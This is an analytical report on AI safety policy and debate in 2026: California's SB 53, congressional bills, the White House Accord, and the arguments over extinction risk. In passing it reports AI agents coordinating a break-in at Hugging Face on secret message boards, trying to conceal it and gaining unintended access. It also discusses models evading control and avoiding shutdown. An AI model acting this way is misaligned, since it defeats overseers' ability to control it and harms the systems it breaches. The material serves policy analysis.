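| Who it covers | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers above the same computing threshold, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write, publish (with redactions) and follow one | The same |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
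| Off switch | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Both bills addressed catastrophic harm. SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting with little human oversight. SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and it explicitly includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. Because these thresholds are far below extinction, a legislator could vote for SB 53 with a smaller disaster in mind, such as a poisoned water supply.

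Startups that opposed the first bill feared the expense and lawsuits. Opponents who release models for anyone to download pointed out that they can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. SB 53 addressed these complaints by dropping the off-switch requirement and the ban on dangerous releases, and by exempting smaller companies from most of its requirements.

SB 53 did not answer Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. He had written that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same computing threshold, and its revenue test narrows the law further, so coverage probably doesn't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The larger difference is that SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model, whereas SB 53 only requires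 the company to explain itself. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report favored transparency, so he may have changed his mind about which kind of law the evidence could support.

The second bill met less resistance, and Anthropic endorsed it. The remaining critics mostly questioned who should regulate and hardly disputed that there was something to regulate. OpenAI wanted California to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with state law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz praised the provisions for startups but complained that states were taking the lead in governing a national market.

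Audits have since returned in a milder form, with rules for auditors instead of a duty to hire them, which is easier to accept. On September 9, 2026, the day after Coxon's posts, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, and OpenAI said it supported the bill, according to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026).

### Congress after Coxon

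Congress had passed no general law on AI safety when Coxon's warning reached it. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, saying he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and "ban superintelligence altogether".

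Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" on *The View*, although he had recently tried to stop states from regulating AI and lost by 99 votes to 1 (The News International, *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). The bill he was negotiating would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

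| Sponsors | What the proposal would do |
|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control |
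| Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and block state laws on AI development for three years |
| Six House members from both parties | Require independent security audits of the most powerful models |
| Thune and Cruz (Republicans) and Klobuchar (Democrat), in draft | Give developers a duty to take reasonable steps against harm, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws |

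Most of these proposals had sponsors from both parties, and several dealt directly with AI escaping control. The Senate draft would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A power to block releases goes well beyond anything in SB 53.

Republican leaders were much less receptive. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that Trump said on September 10 he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. Four days later he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes both this and his description of the issue as a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson called the extinction fears overstated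 and said a moratorium would cause the country to lose its edge over China, but added that companies could slow down if they wanted to. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to design the rules first.

Some Democrats had doubts too. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that such predictions usually damage a person's credibility. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would spare their own staff from learning the subject.

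The proposals were soon delayed. On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce their bipartisan bill the following week. By mid-September, senators expected no quick progress on Sanders's ban, Hawley's bill or a separate kill-switch bill from the Republican John Kennedy, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Cruz and Klobuchar then admitted that their talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

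Timing explains part of this, since the House had four working days left before the election when Coxon resigned. But the senators also disagreed about the substance. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Republicans had to consider a president who opposed new rules. In October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, called Dario Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). When Amodei published his own proposals for a federal law in November, Congress had yet to pass one.

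### A "morally binding" agreement

On September 29, fifteen days after his post about guardrails, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its frontier models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
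2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The first layer also covers models that hack into systems or gain access in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents. With this clause, a president who had dismissed the extinction warnings endorsed work on one of the behaviors behind them, apparently because it had already happened to companies.

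The Accord's title is misleading because readers might think Trump had agreed to regulate what Sanders wanted to ban. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The government's term therefore includes a chatbot that answers questions about passports, whereas Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence in the older sense of AI far beyond human ability.

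Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation. The Accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense, which let the signers interpret it in different ways. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

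Trump relies on a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to carry out the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead it fits the shift from safety to security.

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according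 to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In early December, none of these deadlines had arrived, so it was not yet known whether the companies would meet them.

The Accord is weaker in one respect than the promises AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) said then that they would not release a model if they couldn't keep its risks within their own limits. The Accord's four layers require companies to fix the problems they find, but include no similar promise to withhold a model.

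### A call, a compact and a framework

Other governments offered their own proposals that November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France promoted (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", leaving each signer to decide when that is. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

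On November 23 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. He plans to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

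Burnham's language is closer to the extinction argument than Sunak's was, because he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain could have passed an AI law without waiting for other countries, and a parliamentary committee had asked for one in September. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

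| Measure | What it obliges anyone to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Took effect in January 2026 |
| White House Accord | Nothing by law; six companies have promised controls, auditors and board oversight | First deadlines on December 31 |
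| Paris Call | Nothing by law; signers have promised alerts and some outside testing, without deadlines | Six countries and ten companies have signed |
| UN framework | Nothing yet | Guterres has asked countries to develop it within a year |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | Burnham plans to seek agreement in 2027 |

The only measure in the table with legal force comes from an American state, although the danger it addresses is supposedly global. A global agreement would need the United States and China. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time he announced the Accord, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

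### Why officials like audits

Almost all of these measures include audits and incident reports, whether under the name of safety, security or Super Intelligence. These provisions suit politicians who disagree about extinction, because those who think Coxon was wrong can expect auditors to find ordinary software faults, while those who think he was right can expect them to find the first signs of a system nobody can control. Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call he was glad that the administration already did some testing informally, and that he wanted a law to make sure it continued.

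These measures also avoid Johnson's objection about China, because an auditor can inspect a model while its developer builds the next one. Officials are already familiar with such requirements, since governments require audits of companies' accounts and reports of near misses between aircraft. Like the AI policies that the Obama White House favored in 2016, audits make sense whether or not superintelligence is a real danger, while Sanders's ban makes sense only if it is.

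One objection to audits is that they are far too small a response to the danger that believers describe. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is roughly 1% a year. In a country of about 340 million people, that is more than 3 million expected deaths a year, compared with about 40,000 from road accidents. A government that believed this figure would require more than a timetable and a board meeting. Officials who support audits may doubt the figure, or they may accept it and think that nothing stronger can pass.

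Incident reports have a more specific weakness, because they arrive after something has gone wrong. They help if dangerous systems fail in small ways first, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. But the last step of the existential-risk argument is that nobody can undo the final failure, in which case reporting it would not help.

An audit can find a problem before it causes harm, but it prevents the harm only if somebody acts on it. Under the Accord, an auditor who finds that a company's controls don't work reports to that company's board, and no outsider can stop the release. SB 53 lets a company release a dangerous model after publishing an honest account of it, provided that the company's own safety plan allows the release. The stalled Senate draft would have let the government block such a model.

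Supporters answer that evidence has to come first. Lori Trahan said her disclosure bill should "just be the start", and an audit that finds serious problems might persuade people who have not been persuaded by warnings. This is a reasonable strategy if the audits are rigorous and prompt. But under the Accord, the companies write the minimum standards for their own controls, and although they must hire auditors by December 31, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

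## Can one reject the extinction argument and still support safety work?

Officials who disagree about extinction can vote for the same audits, but such a vote may be only a compromise. A person could also think it through and conclude that AI won't wipe out humanity but still needs serious work to make it safe. The argument for that position has four premises:

1. AI does harm now.
2. People can reduce that harm.
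3. The measures are worth their cost even if extinction is very unlikely.
4. None of this requires a belief about superintelligence.

### Harms, remedies and costs

The first premise is about as well supported as any in the debate. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), argued that AI's damage is already visible. Part of his complaint is that AI is too weak, because people who overstate its abilities encourage hospitals and armies to use it before it is ready. One example is a sepsis-prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. It did well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it.

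Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tell the sepsis story in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the fullest statement of partial acceptance. They also give reasons to think the second premise is true of some harms and doubtful for others. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its license. It is easy to see which company's car hit a pedestrian, so carelessness quickly hurts the company responsible. It is much harder to trace a teenager's unhappiness to a social media feed, and regulators have been slow to act on that harm.

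The second premise also doesn't establish which remedy works. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a swindler, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect email filters and browser warnings to stop more fraud than training models to refuse would. A person can agree that AI fraud is a problem and still think much of what AI companies do about it is misdirected.

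The third premise is a claim about costs, and simple algebra shows when it holds. Let *B* be the present harm that a measure prevents, *C* its cost and *L* the loss if humanity dies out, all in dollars. Let *p* be the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of extinction. The measure is worthwhile if *B* + *pL* > *C*. If a $5 million audit prevents $8 million of ordinary damage, it is worthwhile even to someone who sets *p* at zero. But a freeze on frontier development that cost $100 billion and prevented $10 billion of ordinary damage would be worthwhile only if *pL* exceeded $90 billion.

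Calling extinction "very unlikely" has different policy implications from calling it "impossible". If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and the freeze would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability by about one in a million. People who call extinction very unlikely and trust this arithmetic should support measures far stricter than audits. To support only audits, they need either to think the risk is practically zero or to have a reason not to use this calculation.

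Narayanan and Kapoor do have a reason for leaving extinction out. Insurers can price car accidents from records of past ones, but nobody has a record of past AI takeovers or a precise model of future ones. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and a freeze might make other dangers worse. These are good grounds for distrusting a figure like one in a million, but weaker grounds for leaving extinction out altogether, since a probability that nobody can estimate might be large.

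### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" for technologies that, like electricity and the internet, change society over decades while people remain in control of them. Such technologies can still be important. They consider this course the most typical of the possible outcomes for AI, without claiming it is certain, and their analysis excludes military AI.

They expect AI's effects to come slowly because a better model changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganize their work around those products. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because their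 makers had to collect data on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

The economy has so far behaved much as they predicted. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and agreed with them about jobs, noting that growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and even some occupations that looked vulnerable were adding workers. But he disagreed about danger, because he thought AI's unexpected abilities set it apart from earlier technologies and could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release.

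Slow adoption is a poor defense against attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their reply to Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), that a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organization to change its habits. So their case on safety has to rest on other arguments.

Narayanan and Kapoor break loss of control into two steps. First a more capable system gains power, and then people lose control of it. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step is hard to prevent, so they put their hopes in alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by giving a system access only to what its task requires, stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit, and using simpler, more reliable systems to monitor it.

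They also doubt that a system with dangerous habits would ever get important responsibilities. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible ran red lights and stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They call deception by AI systems an engineering problem and catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is, as astronomers did in 2025 with an asteroid that at first seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth.

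Events in the summer of 2026 seriously challenged this reasoning. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts outside investigators' findings that some 1,200 AI agents coordinated the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents planned the attack on secret message boards they had built, then tried to cover it up. The paperclip argument assumes that people decide how much access a system gets, but these agents took theirs during a test instead of being granted it after years of good behavior.

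The evidence fit other parts of the theory better. The agents left behind tens of thousands of messages that the investigators could read, and many security experts thought basic controls would have prevented many of that summer's incidents. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and she feared that later swarms would be better at hiding what they had done.

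Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would far outperform people, as it does in chess, in relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. They expected it not to do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The mathematical results of 2026, which came roughly two decades before researchers' combined forecast, fit the general prediction badly. They don't refute it, because "relatively few" leaves room for exceptions and a computer can check a proof, much as it can score a game of chess. But they make it riskier to rely on human ability staying close to AI's.

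### Resilience or restriction

What Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue is resilience, meaning a society's capacity to limit damage and recover from it. They sort their proposals into four groups and think the first three would help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labor markets
- funding research on risks, requiring transparency from developers and hiring more technical experts in government
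- setting up early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- promoting competition among AI companies, including through models that anyone can download, and spreading authority over many regulators

Someone terrified of superintelligence could support nearly everything in the first three groups, though the paper acknowledges that the fourth might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Such a person would probably prefer a few closely supervised companies, but the paper argues that this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaw.

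The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. A person with no view about superintelligence can support incident reports, but can't decide whether companies should give away their most powerful models without at least assuming that superintelligence isn't coming soon. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, points out that the case against drastic intervention also has a limit, since it doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

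By May 2026, restriction had more support, and their reply to Thompson explained what they would count as an extraordinary intervention. They were more suspicious of interventions that act on harms that haven't happened, burden people who didn't cause them, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. They considered voluntary testing before release mild. Licenses for models worried them much more, and they compared these with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, during which officials opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing some. The government later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

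Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and Narayanan and Kapoor think rivals can match the best models within months. They argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, hospitals and schools urgently need to use that time to fix their defenses.

They describe a weakness in their own plan. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local bodies to cooperate, and the US government is bad at organizing this. It had taken no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps want. A government that can't organize better security for every hospital may still be able to stop a company from releasing a model. This is a serious argument for restriction, although hospitals would be no safer if the restriction failed.

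The two men have kept to their view since then, with one stated exception. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework was correct and useful unless there was a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, according to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The outline he posted includes a part on why he wasn't very worried about that possibility. In August the pair published an essay, listed in *At a glance*, with early evidence from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. The following month Dario Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Two case studies can't settle who is right, but Narayanan has at least said what would prove his framework wrong. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique from 2026, suggests that the pair's original essay is popular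 mainly because people would like it to be true, though that would have no bearing on whether it is correct.

### Will work on today's systems carry over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the extinction argument and still object to narrower safety work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but conditions in space are different and nobody can reach it for repairs.

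They fear a larger change than the one a probe goes through. A superintelligent system might recognize tests, find options its trainers never thought of, and behave well until nobody could stop it. We would learn almost nothing about such a system from a method that halves a hospital chatbot's errors. David Krueger, a safety researcher who co-wrote the ARCHES report and runs the nonprofit Evitable, goes further in the full title of *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), where he calls all other efforts at resilience meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

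Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the methods won't carry over, it is still worthwhile to prevent a chatbot from misdiagnosing a patient this year, just as it is worthwhile to vaccinate children against malaria even though the vaccine won't prevent human extinction. So the objection doesn't refute partial acceptance. But it does count heavily against anyone who funds work on today's chatbots as a way to prevent extinction, or who treats a company's good record with them as proof that its next model is safe.

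Whether the methods carry over depends largely on how gradual progress is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many small steps, each giving engineers a chance to find mistakes, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect one irreversible step. This is close to the 2015 dispute about a "hard takeoff". AI has improved enormously since then, but nobody has yet observed such a step.

Others question whether the scenario is plausible enough to set the standard. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that were often unsubstantiated. Some papers made consciousness part of the danger, and one assumed that AI would become aware of its own mortality. The reviewers recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how society already uses AI. Their criticism of the journals seems fair, but they searched only two academic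 databases, in September 2024, and much of the argument has taken place in books and online. Carlsmith's version, for instance, doesn't require AI to be conscious.

### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the review of 383 safety papers, offers a view between these two. She distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, in which an uncontrollable superintelligence takes over, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can't withstand a shock. These harms include manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

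In a hypothetical country, AI has put millions of people out of work, voters no longer believe any recording, and power companies run poorly secured AI agents. A cyberattack cuts off the electricity. A healthier society would restore it within days, but here people don't trust official instructions, and riots stop the repair crews. The damage spreads and may become permanent, even though no AI has tried to seize power.

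If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who works on fraud or hospital software may be reducing existential risk without believing in superintelligence. But countries have recovered from wars, depressions and plagues, so Kasirzadeh has to explain why this collapse would be permanent and why it would reach every country. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern with gradual damage but think it is unlikely to be existential, though still extremely serious. They also worry less than she does about attackers and more about companies pursuing profit. The difference hardly affects most policies, since a power company should secure its AI agents in either case, but it matters when such work competes with alignment research for money donors have set aside to prevent extinction.

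### Where the arguments part

Two studies looked for the exact point where people in this debate begin to disagree. One, the podcast analysis by Koçak and colleagues, used only transcripts of episodes released between 2018 and early 2026. Two language models separately extracted the arguments, and a third combined their results. Two people checked 200 of the arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

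The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The table compares the arguments' premises with the root disagreements, which were mostly about causes and forecasts. If people disagreed about everything equally, the two columns would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
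| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present-day fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests talked mostly about facts and seldom disagreed about them. Forecasts made up a tenth of what they said but a quarter of their disagreements. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that there was no credible path to superintelligence soon. Some added that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals.

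People often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts might overlook them. But the software tried to fill in unstated premises, and it found that values accounted for about a third of the disagreements when guests discussed AI companions. This makes it less likely that the figure for extinction is low only because the software missed disputes about values. However, the study was mainly about how dangerous AI is. The dispute over what to do may depend more on values, since Narayanan and Kapoor object to licenses partly out of concern for freedom.

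The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes an "adversarial collaboration" among 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about the danger. The worried participants, who were specialists, gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, gave 0.12%. They read each other's arguments, talked for weeks and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, but neither side moved much.

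Koçak and colleagues note that this project also traced the disagreement to forecasts and beliefs about causes and found little moral conflict. The agreement between the two studies is some evidence for this finding, because they used such different people and methods. The collaboration also found that the sides were much closer about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or other severe harm to humanity, and the worried group saw 40%. Many of these sceptics therefore seem to doubt that such harm will happen this century without ruling it out later.

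### Which evidence could change minds

If this diagnosis is right, repeating facts both sides accept will change few minds. Testing forecasts is more promising, provided people make them in advance and give dates. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about elections is a good example, because anyone can compare AI's forecasts with those of trained humans.

Testing beliefs about causes requires experiments. Researchers could apply the same method for preventing deception to several generations of models, each much more capable than the last. If the method kept working, it would be harder to insist that safety methods break as systems improve. If it failed with each new generation, it would be harder to call deception an ordinary engineering problem. Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that every model in the experiment was too weak to be dangerous, so this kind of evidence can worry sceptics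 more easily than it can reassure people who already accept the extinction argument.

Incidents are less persuasive than one might expect, because people on each side interpret them to fit what they already think. In September 2026, Futrelle told readers of *The Nation* that the summer's break-ins were a reason to be afraid. Ten days later, in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) cited an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as proof that the real danger is mundane and that the labs' fixation on "a coming machine god" makes it worse. The fact that a breach happened is consistent with both views. The agents' messages are more useful for deciding between them, because they show planning and concealment, which a misconfigured server wouldn't produce.

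The participants in the adversarial collaboration chose a similar kind of evidence. One of their best questions was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. That average includes the case where the answer is the one people already expect, so a surprising answer could change their views more.

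### Six commentators

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, came to take AI risk much more seriously. In June 2022 he reported in *The Economist* that OpenAI's GPT-3 had given him a date for the Golden Gate Bridge's second trip across Egypt. He took this as a sign that it had no idea what it was talking about. A year later he said in an interview that AI was advancing far faster than he had expected, that it might soon leave humans behind, and that it could conceivably destroy them. His view had changed on whether the risk was real and how soon it mattered, but he said much less about what anyone should do. He seems to have changed his mind because his forecast failed, as the two studies would lead one to expect.

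Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the extinction statement in May 2023 because he thought AI risk deserved as much effort as pandemics, which he considered "a really low bar". Within days he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", since he didn't believe AI posed that risk. He also endorsed an argument, which Narayanan had co-written, that more urgent dangers deserved more weight. He supported spending money on AI risk, but anyone counting signatures would have wrongly included him among those who believed AI could cause extinction.

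The computer scientist Scott Aaronson spent two years working on safety at OpenAI without being convinced of doom. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he refused to keep claiming that AI would never do the next impressive thing, but he didn't fully accept Yudkowsky's scenario. Later, in a post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he was still much less confident than its writers. He doubted that an AI system's goals were as independent of its abilities as they supposed, and he thought practical bottlenecks would slow a takeover by tiny self-copying machines. Though his estimate of the risk stayed low, he firmly supported caution, and he thought that even a reader who accepted a quarter of the book would probably finish it wanting governments to be more careful.

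Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, limited himself to the narrower concerns. His *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, from late 2025, objected to the attention Yudkowsky was getting. The day after Anthropic employees backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, Newport wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He denied that OpenAI or Anthropic could build superintelligence, but he called OpenAI's experiments with agents reckless. He thought the incidents justified restraining the companies but did not see them as a reason to believe the companies' employees.

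Futrelle wrote his essay for people on the left who had dismissed Coxon's posts as marketing. He asked how a man who attacked his employer as he left could be advertising for it. He took the possibility of a takeover seriously and thought it might be close, but his case didn't depend on it. He pointed out that even if no AI agent ever went rogue again, criminals could direct a similar swarm at the systems that control water plants. He called for aggressive regulation. The essay doesn't establish that he had ever been a sceptic, so it is better evidence of how the argument reached the left than of a conversion.

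Steven Pinker's view of AI extinction risk has hardly changed since he expressed doubts about it in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In January 2019, replying to critics on the blog Why Evolution Is True, he said that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was making paperclips, because engineers always add safeguards. "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard," he wrote. His argument depends on someone designing the guard, which is a reason to fund safety research. In March 2023 he complained that the discussion was "unmoored" from what scientists know about minds and real AI, and the blog Marginal Revolution quoted him with qualified approval.

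Three years later the blogger Scott Alexander, who had tried in 2015 to show how little the two camps disagreed, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, whose subtitle called AI's dangers real and doomerism possibly counterproductive. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that Pinker's writing on the subject had been "dishonorable". In November, Pinker (2026) replied in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, where he distinguished AI safety from AI doom and noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three.

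In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) observed that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous, both want governments to regulate it, and neither wants a ban. They agree only loosely on the third question, because someone who expects at least a one-in-five chance of extinction and someone who expects almost none could both support regulation but want very different laws.
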